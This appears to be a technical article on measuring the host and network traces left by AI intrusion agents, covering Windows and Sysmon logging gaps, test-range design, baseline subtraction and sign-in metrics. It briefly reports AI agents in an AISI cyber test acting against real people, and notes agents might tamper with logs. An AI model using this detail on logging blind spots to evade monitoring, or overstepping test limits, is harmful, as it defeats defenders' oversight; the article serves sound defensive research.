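# Measuring the traces AI intruders leave on hosts and networks

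## What an intrusion leaves behind and where it is recorded

When someone signs in, starts a program or opens a network connection, the operating system can record it in a log. Routers and cloud services keep logs of their own. An intruder's activity appears in these logs alongside ordinary use. Security teams search the logs for intrusions under way and use them afterwards to work out what happened.

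An AI intrusion agent is a language model that runs commands towards a goal, with no person choosing each step. The model proposes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by three parts: access to a language model, a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools such as a command shell. The paper is about assistants that employees install without permission, but the definition also fits an intruder, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The surrounding program usually keeps an agent transcript, a record of the commands, their outputs and sometimes the model's reasoning.

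The footprint of an intrusion is all the recorded traces it adds to the hosts (computers), network and services it touches. A step that no log recorded adds nothing to the footprint, however much harm it did. The footprint also excludes the baseline, which is the entries the same machines would have written anyway. Separating the two requires a carefully prepared test. The agent's transcript is excluded too, because it is kept on the agent's side and defenders rarely get to read it.

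An AI intruder's footprint may contain no sign of AI. Canale and Soulis compared what two agents left on the Windows machine where they ran. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left evidence in all six places they checked, from installed packages to history folders. A short home-made Python script left two traces, a network connection and a command shell. If an intruder's model and loop run on the attacker's own computer, the victim's machines receive only commands, which can look like commands typed by a person.

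### One sign-in and one command

An agent signs in from one Windows machine to another with a valid administrator account and runs a single command that prints the Windows version, as administrators do every day. It uses WinRS, a remote-command tool that comes with Windows.

JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer emergencies, ran 49 tools that intruders are likely to use and examined the logs after each. It did this to give investigators a reference for reading the traces these tools leave, according to its *Research Report Released* (2017). Its sheet on the remote-command tool, *WinRS*, covers both the machine that sends the command and the one that runs it, with extra logging switched on.

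When winrs.exe runs a command on a second machine, the first machine's log records the program's start and its full command line, including the second machine's name and the command to run there. The program also creates two keys in the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. The Windows process that handles sign-ins contacts the domain controller, the server that verifies accounts, and winrs.exe connects to the second machine on port 5985. The second machine's authentication log records a successful network sign-in. On that machine, Windows starts a helper process, which starts a command shell, which runs the command, and then both processes exit. Each machine also writes a prefetch file, a small file that helps Windows start the same program faster next time.

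| Kind of record | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and sign-out | none | 2 sign-ins, 2 lists of special privileges, 1 sign-out |
| Process start | 1 process, 2 entries | 2 processes, 4 entries |
| Network connection (Sysmon only) | 5 | 4 |
| File creation (Sysmon only) | 1 | 1 |
| Registry change | 2 keys created | none; 1 key opened for reading |
| Remote-management service log | 8 | 31 |
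| All event-log entries on the sheet | 33 | 63 |

One command accounts for 96 entries, many of which repeat each other. Two logs record every process start, and one sign-in appears as two sign-in events. The nine Sysmon connection events probably describe seven connections, since both machines log the two that run between them. The second machine's entries list that machine as the source of the connection, although the first machine opened it. Only the matching entry in the Windows security log marks the traffic as inbound.

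A Windows service process created the prefetch files, so a tester who counts only files written by the agent's own processes will miss them. They are still part of the footprint because they would not have appeared without the agent. A third machine, the domain controller, also has a record, because the first machine requested its ticket there. Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on* describes an identifier that can link the sign-in to that record.

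The sheet contains no network-side records, but they can be inferred from the connections. If a router between the machines exported flow records (summaries of single connections), it would write two for port 5985 and up to five for the domain controller. Each would include the endpoints, ports, times and byte counts, but not the account, program or command.

PsExec, a Microsoft administration tool, also runs a command on a remote machine but leaves a different footprint. According to JPCERT/CC's *PsExec*, it copies a program file to the second machine, installs it as a service, and removes both when it finishes. Sysmon logs eleven registry events on that machine for the service alone, whereas WinRS changed nothing in the registry. Log entries about the arrival and removal of the service and its file remain after both are gone, so an examiner who compares the disk before and after will find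 less than one who reads the logs.

### What each log records and omits

**Sysmon** is a Microsoft tool that logs detailed Windows activity. It numbers its events by type:

- 1 and 5: a process starts or ends
- 3: a process makes a network connection
- 11: a process creates or overwrites a file
- 12, 13 and 14: a registry key or value appears, disappears, changes or gets a new name
- 22: a process looks up a network name

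Sysmon's event 1 records the full command line, the parent process and a unique identifier that links later events to the same process. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* explains that event 3 is off by default because of its volume. No event type covers ordinary reading of files or registry values, and none records a command's output. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024) states that event 13 includes the value written if it is one of two numeric types, but JPCERT/CC's PsExec sheet shows text values as well, so a tester should check what the installed version records.

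**The Windows security log** records sign-ins. Microsoft's *Audit logon events* lists the main event numbers: 4624 for a successful sign-in, 4625 for a failed one, 4634 and 4647 for signing out, and 4648 for a sign-in with explicitly supplied credentials. Windows writes event 4624 on the machine that someone signed in *to*, so the first machine in the example has none. The fields for the source of a sign-in are often incomplete. Microsoft warns that records of network sign-ins through Kerberos, the usual protocol in a company network, probably lack the source machine's name, and that records of those through the older NTLM protocol lack its address.

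The same log can record process starts, as event 4688, but Microsoft's *Command line process auditing* lists this as not configured by default, and recording the command line requires a further setting. Recording file and registry changes requires a setting on each folder or key, according to EventSentry's *System Monitor*, a page from a vendor whose product monitors Sysmon. An investigator who has only sign-in and process-start records soon reaches questions they can't answer. In a typical case from Perez's *Building a Detection Foundation*, the team knows that PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, ran, but not what it connected to.

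**Linux audit logs** come from a part of the Linux kernel that monitors system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. An administrator loads rules, and the kernel records only the calls that match them. A single command can produce several records with the same event number, one for the call, one for the arguments and others for the file paths, so counting lines overstates the number of events. The records normally don't include file contents or command output.

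**Flow records and packet captures** come from the network. A packet capture keeps the traffic itself, which in the PsExec case includes the user name, the shared folders and the names of the files that passed between the machines. Encryption hides most such content, and storage costs usually keep captures short. Flow records are far smaller and can cover months, but they only summarize each connection, and some equipment samples the traffic and misses short connections. Both record only traffic that passes the collector. Canale and Soulis point out that an observer on the network can establish that a connection took place but not which process opened it.

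**Cloud audit logs** record calls to a provider's interface, such as requests to create a server or read a stored password, along with the caller's identity, the time, the source address and the result. Providers often don't log reads of stored files unless the customer turns this on. Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines, has an audit log of requests to its central server. A policy file sets how much is logged about each request, from nothing to the full text of the request and reply. Neither log records what happens inside a machine. If someone opens a shell in a container, the Kubernetes log can include the request for the shell, but the commands typed there are lost unless something on the host records them.

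Defenders collect these events, together called telemetry, in a central store where they can search them and run rules over them. Few organisations collect everything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* begins its detailed advice with endpoint detection products, which are commercial tools that record host activity and raise alerts. It then covers network devices and domain controllers, and lists ordinary Windows machines fifth.

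### From action to notice

An action is one step the agent takes. An event is one entry in a log. An alert is a message that a detection system raises when events match a rule or look unusual. Notice occurs when a person reads an alert or the events themselves and understands that something is wrong. Test results often don't separate these four, but actions can produce no events, events can raise no alerts, and alerts can go unnoticed.

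If the agent runs the version command in a shell already open on the first machine, before it signs in anywhere, the shell handles the command without starting a process, opening a connection or writing a file. The action appears in the transcript, but Sysmon logs no event. Running the same command remotely produces 96 entries and quite possibly no alert, because every entry is consistent with an administrator at work. Microsoft notes that no single Sysmon event indicates malicious activity by itself. The defenders might have a rule for remote commands that raises a low-severity alert, but if that alert waits in a queue with several hundred others until someone clears them in bulk, nobody has noticed the activity.

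In practice, many events raise no alert. In the *StealthCup* contest (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025), 52 people in 12 teams attacked a replica of an industrial company's network and collected penalty points for the alerts they caused. Of the 32 techniques they used, 11 raised no alert in any of seven detection set-ups. The organisers kept host logs and full packet captures throughout, so a general lack of records probably doesn't explain this. Before the contest, their tuned rules had caught every one of their own planned attacks. The contestants were human professionals who were trying to avoid alerts and could watch them arrive, so the figure is not an estimate for an AI agent without that aim. It does show that rules that catch rehearsed attacks can miss an attacker who uses a different method.

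False alarms are one reason alerts go unread, and they were common in the same contest. In the three teams' runs that Kern and colleagues examined for false alarms, between 68 and 95 percent of the alerts from Wazuh, an open-source detection system, concerned harmless activity. A commercial endpoint product in the same runs raised no false alarms. An alert count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which system produced it and that system's rate of false alarms. Even a count above zero does not prove that the system reacted to the intruder.

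Recent tests of AI attackers differ in how well they keep these stages apart. In *ZERO-APT* (2026), an AI defender reads Sysmon events in one-minute windows and never sees the attacker's plans or commands, which keeps actions separate from events. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) measures the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first "detection event", which can be an alert, a log entry or a response. Read literally, this definition would count the WinRS example as detected within moments, although no rule had matched and nobody had looked. Detection times measured this way cannot be compared with times measured to the first alert, let alone to when a person notices the intrusion.

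### Two questions about a footprint

People who measure footprints want to know which counts predict detectability, the probability that a stated set of defenders and tools would notice an intrusion within a stated time. The example gives little support for assuming that more events mean a greater chance of notice. The remote-management service wrote 31 entries on the second machine for one routine command, while PsExec's installation of a new service produces a single entry in the Windows system log, and a defender may well care more about that entry than about the 31. Tests against real detection systems and real analysts are needed to establish which counts predict detectability.

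The other question is how much of an operation responders can reconstruct afterwards, even if nobody noticed it at the time. *SecRespond* (2026) is a benchmark that tests AI investigators on this task using ten simulated intrusions. The investigator receives a read-only copy of the compromised machine's disk, together with any alerts, and has to reconstruct the attack from logs, changed settings and leftover files. Real responders may arrive after some of the records have expired. The baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

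*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a study of remote-access malware driven by small language models, argues that when the intruder is an AI agent, responders need to establish why it chose its commands and what evidence prompted them, in addition to which commands ran. The logs on the second machine contain the version command word for word, but not its output or what the agent meant to do with it.

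## Setting up a test so that each trace can be assigned to the agent

Responders to a real intrusion have to work out which log entries the intruder caused. A tester has an easier job, because the tester controls the network, knows when the agent started and can run the same network again without it. Most tests of this kind take place in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. The procedure has eight steps:

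1. Fix the logging settings and publish them.
2. Synchronise the clocks.
3. Simulate ordinary users.
4. Record several runs with no intruder.
5. Run the agent.
6. Keep its transcript.
7. Store the raw logs away from the machines under attack.
8. Reset the range and repeat.

*Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (Sommestad, 2026) describes a procedure close to this one. The data come from two-hour attacks on a fictional network of 37 machines in a cyber range at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that picks its actions from a prepared pool. Its event counts therefore can't be used to estimate how many events an AI agent would produce, but the same set-up would work for testing an AI agent.

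### Before the agent runs

Nobody can repeat a count of traces without knowing the logging settings used, and Windows keeps these in several places. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) lists three: the access lists on individual files and registry keys, the local security policy, and the firewall. Sysmon also has a configuration file, and Linux auditing has its own rules. A tester should publish all these settings, along with the software versions and the sampling rate of any flow collector. Sommestad drew on SwiftOnSecurity's widely used Sysmon configuration and added 586 rules from Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Naming a project may not be enough to identify the settings, because a project can offer more than one configuration. *sysmon modular*, another public source of Sysmon configurations, offers several, including one that users should load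 only for the length of an experiment.

The settings also have to stay the same during the run. Sysmon writes event 16 when its configuration changes, and *Sysmon Events* notes that no filter can remove this event. The event covers only changes made through Sysmon's own program, so a tester should also compare checksums of the settings taken before and after each run.

All the machines, the log store and the computer that runs the agent should set their clocks from one server. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026) describes capturing host, network and browser logs simultaneously so that their timelines match, but simultaneous capture does not correct a wrong clock. When a tester restores a virtual machine from a saved copy, its clock can start at the time the copy was made. Kerberos by default rejects sign-ins when two clocks differ by more than five minutes, so a wrong clock can also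 add failed sign-ins that the agent did not cause. The tester should record each machine's clock error at the start and end of a run.

Including ordinary users makes the test harder but more useful. In Sommestad's range, simulated users exchange emails, open files and visit internal web pages on a schedule. A simulated administrator occasionally connects to other machines and runs commands with Remote Desktop, PsExec or WMI, a Windows management service. The administrator's sessions matter most for attribution because an intruder's would look much the same. *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021) presents SOCBED, an open-source alternative that simulates a small company with its users and attackers so that other groups can generate comparable logs.

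The StealthCup contest had very little user activity, so Kern and colleagues excluded detection methods that learn what is normal. Two vendors of such products declined to take part because they need roughly 500 machines for a meaningful baseline, and each team's network had 13. A small test network can be large enough for counting the agent's events but too small for testing whether those events would look unusual.

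The tester next records runs with no intruder, which should have the same length, time of day and user schedule as the runs with the agent. Sommestad recorded several two-hour periods without an attacker or a defender, some with simulated users and some without. Software matched alerts to possible attack steps every 30 seconds, and any match in these periods had to be false. For each kind of attack step, the chance of a false match averaged 1.7 percent per check without users and 3.3 percent with them. Over the 240 checks in two hours, that comes to about four false matches per kind of step without users and eight with them. A tester who had recorded only the attacks might have attributed all of these to the intruder.

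### During and after the run

The agent should have no route out of the range unless the test requires one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave agents internet access during a cyber test, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which included tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of runs. Containment is mainly for safety, but it also affects the count of traces, because an agent that acts on an outside system leaves some of its traces in logs that the tester does not hold.

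The transcript should include the time of every command and be stored on a computer outside the range, where neither the agent nor the defenders can change it. Sommestad kept Lore's action log in a separate control network so that the defending software could not read it. StealthCup's organisers chose not to put logging software on the contestants' machines and relied on written accounts instead. Kern and colleagues compared the contest with a government advisory on a real hacking group and found that contestants had used 28 of the group's techniques. The written accounts described 19 of them, and the other nine appeared only in the forensic records. An AI agent's transcript is much easier to collect than an honest and complete account from a person, but it can also have gaps. If the agent starts a script that keeps running in the background, the transcript may contain only the command that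 started it.

The attacked machines should send their raw logs elsewhere as they write them. Like related work, *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), which traces attacks through audit logs, assumes that the logs are complete and trustworthy, but it concedes that attackers may tamper with them. StealthCup prohibited tampering. A contestant who wants the prize has a reason to obey that rule, but a tester should not rely on an AI agent to obey it. Sommestad's setup is safer because it stored the logs in a monitoring network that no agent could reach.

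Local logs can also lose data without tampering. In a test for *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026), Sysmon wrote about 2.5 to 3 GB per machine per day. At that rate, a local log limited to 64 MB would fill in little more than half an hour and, with typical settings, start overwriting its oldest entries. The central copy may also be incomplete. Rapid7's *sysmon installer events monitor overview* warns customers who manage Sysmon themselves that the company filters the events again in its cloud, so a search there may not return everything the machine recorded. The tester should therefore keep the unfiltered copy and compare its totals with the totals on the machines.

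Before each attack, Sommestad restored every machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its state, and then waited half an hour for the network to settle. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made. Without a reset, such a head start would make the second model's footprint too small. Restoring a snapshot also erases anything added to the local logs since it was taken, which is another reason to store the logs elsewhere.

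### Subtracting the baseline

The simplest way to estimate how many events the agent caused is to count all events in the run with the agent and subtract the average count from runs of the same length without it. This method doesn't require knowing which process caused each event, and it also counts events that Windows services write on the agent's behalf.

The weakness of subtracting a baseline is that background activity varies between runs. In an invented example, ten four-hour runs without an intruder average 41,200 process starts, with a standard deviation of 1,500. The run with the agent has 42,100, which is 900 above the average, or only 0.6 standard deviations. If the counts follow a normal distribution, about 27 percent of runs with no intruder would have 42,100 or more.

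Both the single attacked run and the baseline average are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is 1,500 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 1,570. The 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's contribution runs from roughly −2,700 to 4,500, so the agent might have started no processes or several thousand.

More runs help, but slowly. With equal numbers of runs with and without the agent, the number needed of each is about

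n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1,500 / d)²

where d is the number of process starts the agent really adds. The constants allow a 5 percent chance of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. If d is 900, the tester needs 44 runs of each kind. If d is 640, the tester needs 87 of each, or 29 days of continuous running before any time for resets.

Subtracting narrower counts usually works better. Suppose the ten baseline runs contain no newly installed services and the attacked run contains three. Zero in ten runs is compatible with an ordinary rate of up to about 0.3 per run, but even at that rate, three or more would appear in a single run by chance only about four times in a thousand. Subtraction works well for events that ordinary use rarely produces, but badly for process starts, which number in the thousands even without an attack.

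Adding more runs does not correct for differences between the baseline and the attacked run that the agent did not cause. For example, a nightly virus scan may fall inside one run and outside another. The agent may also suppress ordinary events. If it locks a user's account, that user's remaining work never happens, and the difference between the runs understates what the agent did. Defenders can also suppress ordinary events, as in Sommestad's experiments, where they could switch machines off.

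A cruder method than subtraction is to label everything in the attack period as malicious. *LMDG* (2025), which describes a way to generate data on intruders moving between machines, calls this "injection timing" and points out that it assumes nothing harmless happens during the attack. In the example, it would assign all 42,100 process starts to the agent. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reduces the problem by recording when each attack step ran and performing no other user activity during that time. This makes the labels cleaner, but the operating system's background work continues, and the logs cannot show how an attack looks among ordinary use.

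### Tracing descent from the agent

The other way to find the agent's events is to start from something that certainly belongs to the agent and follow the links from it. On each machine, *LMDG* starts from the known attack programs, builds a tree of the processes that descend from them, and labels the log entries and network connections that belong to the tree.

A tester can do the same with an AI agent, starting from the first process, session or credential in the transcript. Sysmon's process identifiers then link each parent process to its children, and each process to its files, registry changes and connections. In the WinRS example, these links lead from the agent's shell to winrs.exe on the first machine and stop there, because a Windows service starts the helper process on the second machine. The tester then finds the sign-in on the second machine that matches the connection's source,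 account and time, and uses its session identifier to add the processes that ran in that session.

In the invented example, tracing assigns 640 process starts to the agent. This figure does not depend on how busy the ordinary users were, so the 1,500 standard deviation no longer matters. Nor does it conflict with the 900 from subtraction, since the gap of 260 is far smaller than the noise in that estimate. Tracing has errors of its own, however, and they arise in three common situations:

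- **Services that act for the agent.** The prefetch files in the WinRS example fall outside the agent's tree for this reason. A database server that answers the agent's query likewise does the work in a process that was running long before the agent arrived. If the agent installs a service, Windows starts it, often in a system session that many other services share.
- **Scheduled tasks.** If the agent creates a task that runs an hour later, the task scheduler becomes the new process's parent. The tester has to connect the two through the task's name, which requires a record of the task's creation. If the task runs after the test has ended, subtraction misses it too.
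- **Shared accounts.** An agent that obtains the simulated administrator's password will sign in under the same name as the administrator. Tracing by credential then assigns the administrator's work to the agent. The tester can separate them by source machine and session, unless both work from the same machine in the same session.

Services and tasks make the traced count too low. A tester can check for missed events by listing process starts that fall outside the tree and have a combination of program and parent process that never occurs in the baseline runs. This list is usually short enough to read by hand. Shared accounts make the count too high. Using a dedicated account for the agent's first sign-in helps, but only until the agent obtains another user's account.

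The tester should report results from both methods. The traced count is the better estimate of common events such as process starts, and subtraction is a useful check on rare ones. If neither method can show who caused an event, the tester should report it as unassigned.

### Same attack, different count

A change in the logging settings can change the count as much as a change of attacker would. The single remote command in the WinRS example produced 96 entries on JPCERT/CC's sheet, which lists the records in enough detail to work out what other settings would have kept:

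| Records the tester keeps | Entries from the same command |
|---|---|
| Everything on the sheet | 96 |
| All except Sysmon's connection events | 87 |
| All except the remote-management service's log | 57 |
| All except both of these | 48 |

Sysmon doesn't log connection events by default, so the situation in the second row can arise without an unusual choice. A tester who saw 96 entries from one agent and 48 from another might conclude that the second was twice as stealthy, even though both had run the same command.

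For some techniques the count falls to zero. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* reports a test with a script from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack simulations. The script uses WMI to make a program run again later. Sysmon has three event types for such changes (19, 20 and 21), but the test produced none of them under the default settings. The paper argues for Velociraptor, which can find the change by examining the machine itself. The result also shows that a Sysmon count of zero means little unless the reader knows the relevant event type was on.

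The logging filters that organisations use affect some counts far more than others. *Exploration of Enterprise Server Data to Assess Ease of Modeling System Behavior* (2022) examined servers with a widely deployed Sysmon rule set. The rules removed most process events that come from Windows itself or from regular activity. They kept network connections only from programs or ports on a list of suspicious ones, and registry changes only for selected entries. The same servers recorded sign-ins without any filter. Sign-in counts from such an environment could reasonably be compared with those from another, but process and connection counts partly depend on the filter's rules.

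A filter can damage tracing more than it damages a simple count. If it removes one process start in the middle of a tree, the children refer to a parent that is missing from the log, and the tester may be unable to assign the whole branch to the agent.

The choice of monitoring tool also affects which traces are recorded. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) listed 85 kinds of security-relevant activity and checked which tools recorded them. Existing tools covered between 40 and 75 percent, and the paper's own combination covered 83.5 percent. Because both the list and the top-scoring combination came from the same paper, the ranking deserves less weight than the spread between existing tools.

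The best remedy is to record with as little filtering as the machines can handle and apply the filters afterwards. The tester can then report the same attack's count under several published configurations, so that readers can compare it with results from elsewhere. For 40 Windows machines at the volume given above, this requires 100 to 120 GB of storage a day, which is manageable for a test of a few days.

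### What published ranges record

Some published data sets contain most of the data needed to count a footprint. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) uses the AIT Log Data Set, which covers eight simulated company networks. Ordinary behaviour runs continuously, attack steps occur at known times, and labels mark individual log lines. The records include sign-ins, Linux audit logs and packet captures. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* contains 2.3 million events from 800 sessions of ordinary use and 70 attack sessions, with Sysmon, Windows and network records for each. Its many separate ordinary sessions make it useful for studying how much the baseline varies.

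Analysts need to select from Sommestad's data before counting an attack's traces. Lore's entry machine sent no events to the central store, so the store lacks the first part of every attack. In some episodes, a bug also stopped machines from reporting alerts when their traffic was blocked. The documentation marks these episodes, and a careful analyst would leave them out. The midnight episodes are a good place to start because their defender does nothing, so the attack runs without interruption.

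Other ranges have recording tools but report other kinds of results. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of AI defenders, uses two ranges that combine an office network with an industrial control system. Both run Security Onion, which collects and searches security logs, and Velociraptor on the hosts. The attackers must capture hidden flags or interfere with the control system. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measures success by the number of machines on which the attacker gains the highest privileges. In its best session on one network, the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered in 4 hours and 11 minutes. That score doesn't measure how many events the attacker generated, which could be a few hundred or a few million.

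*CyberSleuth* (Fumero, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI investigators on 30 controlled web attacks. It avoided the attribution problem by assuming that someone had already removed all unrelated traffic. That simplification is fair for testing investigators, but removing unrelated traffic is most of the work in a footprint test.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

Much of the public evidence on how far AI agents can get through a network comes from AISI's two best-known ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones and lead from reconnaissance to the theft of data from a protected internal database. The agent works from Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools, and may use up to 100 million tokens,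 the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

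AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that neither range had active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger alerts. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had, however, included defensive tools in the institute's approach to building ranges.

These results therefore give no estimate of footprint. The score counts completed steps, so two agents that reach step 22 score the same whether they ran 50 commands or 5,000. Token use doesn't measure footprint either, since a model can generate a million tokens of reasoning about a file it has already copied. The machines had no defensive tools but may still have kept logs, because operating systems record some activity by default. Even a full set of logs would not show how small a footprint the same agents would leave if alerts counted against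 them, because the agents in these runs had no reason to limit their traces.

A newer AISI range, Zero Energy, is closer to a defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. The machines had automated endpoint protection, but Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that there was no security operations centre (a team that watches for alerts), no human or AI incident response, and no real users. The results show that the protection did not stop the models, but not how many alerts they caused or whether a person would have acted on one.

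Zorz reports that the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The slower model's logs would therefore contain nearly three times as much background activity, and each model would need baseline runs of matching length. Zorz also reports that a router misconfiguration let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the range. In StealthCup, Kern and colleagues assumed that all activity from the contestants' starting machine was the attacker's. On Zero Energy, that rule would have missed the traffic with a false source address, and a tester would have needed the agent's transcript to find it.

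## Counting traces on hosts and in sign-in records

In the invented example, tracing assigned 640 process starts to the agent. An agent could reach that total by running one program 640 times or 640 programs once each, and the total excludes any files, settings and accounts the agent touched. A tester therefore needs several measures, each limited to events that tracing or subtraction has assigned to the agent.

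### Measures for each kind of host trace

| Measure | How to count it | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Process starts | One for each process, however many logs record it | How much the agent ran |
| Distinct command lines | Different command lines among those starts | How varied the work was |
| Depth of process tree | Longest chain of parents and children on one host | How far programs started other programs |
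| Files created, changed and deleted | Distinct file paths, in three separate counts | Effects on the disk |
| Registry keys changed | Distinct keys that appear, disappear or get new values | Changes to Windows and program settings |
| Services and scheduled tasks added | New entries of each kind | Programs the agent arranged for the system to run |
| Changes that survive a reboot | Differences that remain after a restart and that run a program or give access | Lasting access |

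Counting processes rather than log entries avoids counting the same start twice. The WinRS command produced six process-start entries but only three processes.

To count distinct command lines, the tester has to decide what counts as different. Programs often put random temporary file names in their command lines, so identical work can look new each time. Suppose the agent's 640 starts include 410 different command lines as logged, but 350 after the tester replaces those names with a placeholder. The lower figure measures variety better, but other testers need the replacement rules to reproduce it.

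Depth must be counted separately on each host, because the process chain breaks wherever a Windows service starts a process on the agent's behalf. On the second machine in the WinRS example, the helper process started the shell, so the depth is two. Depth is a poor way to tell an AI agent from other software. Canale and Soulis tested two simple rules that used only process trees and network connections. Both rules flagged every "behavioural twin", a program that did the same things as an agent but connected to a service with no AI behind it. Package installers and build tools also start shells while connected to the internet.

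If process logging was off, the execution history that Windows keeps can partly replace it. Canale and Soulis read prefetch files and the records of the Background Activity Moderator, a Windows component that tracks which programs each user ran recently. Neither source holds full command lines, so an investigator can use them to count distinct programs but not commands.

File counts are most complete when the tester combines Sysmon logs with a comparison of the disk before and after the run. Sysmon records the creation or overwriting of a file as event 11 and its deletion as event 23 or 26, if the configuration includes them. It records none of these events when the agent adds text to the end of an existing file. The disk comparison finds the added text but misses any file that the agent both created and deleted during the run. If antivirus software deletes a file the agent brought in, that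 deletion is part of the footprint, but the tester should list it separately from the agent's own deletions.

Registry counts should include distinct keys rather than events, because one change can produce many events. PsExec's temporary service produced eleven. Windows records a new service as event 7045 in the system log and, if the right audit setting is on, a new scheduled task as event 4698 in the security log. On Linux, new services and scheduled jobs mostly appear as new or changed files in a few known folders.

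To count changes that survive a reboot, the tester restarts the machine after the run and compares it with a copy that went through the same restart without the agent. The count includes new services, tasks, accounts and sign-in keys, as well as any program left where a web server will run it. If one of the three services the agent added in the invented example removed itself, as PsExec's does, only two would count. The restart should come last, after the tester has saved the logs and a copy of memory, because it ends every running process.

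### Measures for sign-ins

The failed-to-successful ratio is the number of failed sign-ins divided by the number of successful ones. The distinct-account count is the number of different accounts the agent tried. An account-host pair is one account signing in to one machine, and a pair is new if it never occurred in the baseline.

Suppose an agent tries one password on 40 accounts on a server. The password works for one account, which the agent then uses to sign in to six other machines. The account's owner normally uses two of these seven machines. A second agent finds the same password in a file and signs in to the same seven machines.

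| Measure | Agent that guesses | Agent that finds the password |
|---|---|---|
| Failed sign-ins | 39 | 0 |
| Successful sign-ins | 7 | 7 |
| Failed-to-successful ratio | 5.6 | 0 |
| Distinct accounts tried | 40 | 1 |
| Distinct pairs tried | 46 | 7 |
| Successful pairs new to the baseline | 5 | 5 |

The ratio of failed to successful sign-ins and the number of accounts depend heavily on guessing. The new successful pairs depend on where the agent went with the account, so they are the same for both agents. A tester should publish the failed and successful counts with the ratio, because a ratio of 5 could come from 5 failures or 5,000, and the ratio is undefined for an agent that never signs in successfully.

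Windows logs complicate these counts. The single WinRS sign-in appeared as two successful sign-in events, so the tester has to group events by account, source and time. A wrong password under Kerberos may leave a record only on the domain controller, as event 4771, so a count based only on event 4625 would be too low. Windows computers also sign in to each other with their own accounts, which would inflate the number of accounts if the tester had to rely on subtraction.

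The number of new user-machine pairs depends on the length of the baseline, because ordinary users also sign in to machines they have not used before. With ten baseline runs, a tester can treat each in turn as the attacked run and count the pairs missing from the other nine. If ordinary runs average four new pairs, the agent's five would not stand out. Simulated users who follow a fixed schedule produce few new pairs, so the measure will probably look more useful in a cyber range than in a company where people change jobs and borrow desks.

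### Weighting events by rarity

The measures so far give a program that runs thousands of times a day the same weight as one that nobody in the organisation has used for a year. A common correction is to weight each event by its rarity:

w(e) = −log₂ p(e)

where p(e) is the event's baseline frequency, meaning its share of all baseline events of the same type. With base 2, the weight is in bits, and each halving of the frequency adds one bit.

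The ten baseline runs in the invented example contain 412,000 process starts. Suppose 61,800 of them launch a program that forwards logs to the central store, and two launch a tool for managing accounts.

- Log forwarder: p = 61,800 / 412,000 = 0.15, so w = −log₂ 0.15 ≈ 2.7 bits
- Account tool: p = 2 / 412,000 ≈ 0.0000049, so w = −log₂ 0.0000049 ≈ 17.7 bits

One start of the account tool therefore has about the same weight as six or seven starts of the log forwarder. A program that never appears in the baseline has a frequency of zero and an infinite weight. The usual fix is to add one to every program's count and include a category for unseen programs. If the baseline contains 300 different programs, an unseen program gets 18.7 bits, and the account tool's weight drops slightly, to 17.1.

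The sum of the weights still depends on the number of events. If the agent started a program as common as the log forwarder 600 times, those starts would add about 1,640 bits, and the account tool's single start would barely change the total. The sum also measures the improbability of the whole run only if events are independent, and they are not when an agent repeats a command. Counting each kind of event once, or counting the events above a fixed weight, is more informative. A threshold of 15 bits would include programs that started 12 times or fewer in the ten baseline runs.

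The weights also depend on which events the tester treats as the same. HawkinsOperations' *When AI tooling looks like a LOLBin* describes a search through Windows process-start records in which PowerShell had started hundreds of times from an unexpected parent. AI tooling was the cause, though the activity at first looked like an intruder misusing PowerShell. The most frequent entry belonged to the log forwarder. If the tester counts only program names, hundreds of PowerShell starts look routine, but counting pairs of parent and program makes the same starts rare in any baseline without the tool. Full command lines are so often unique that counting them makes nearly everything look rare, so parent and program pairs are a reasonable default.

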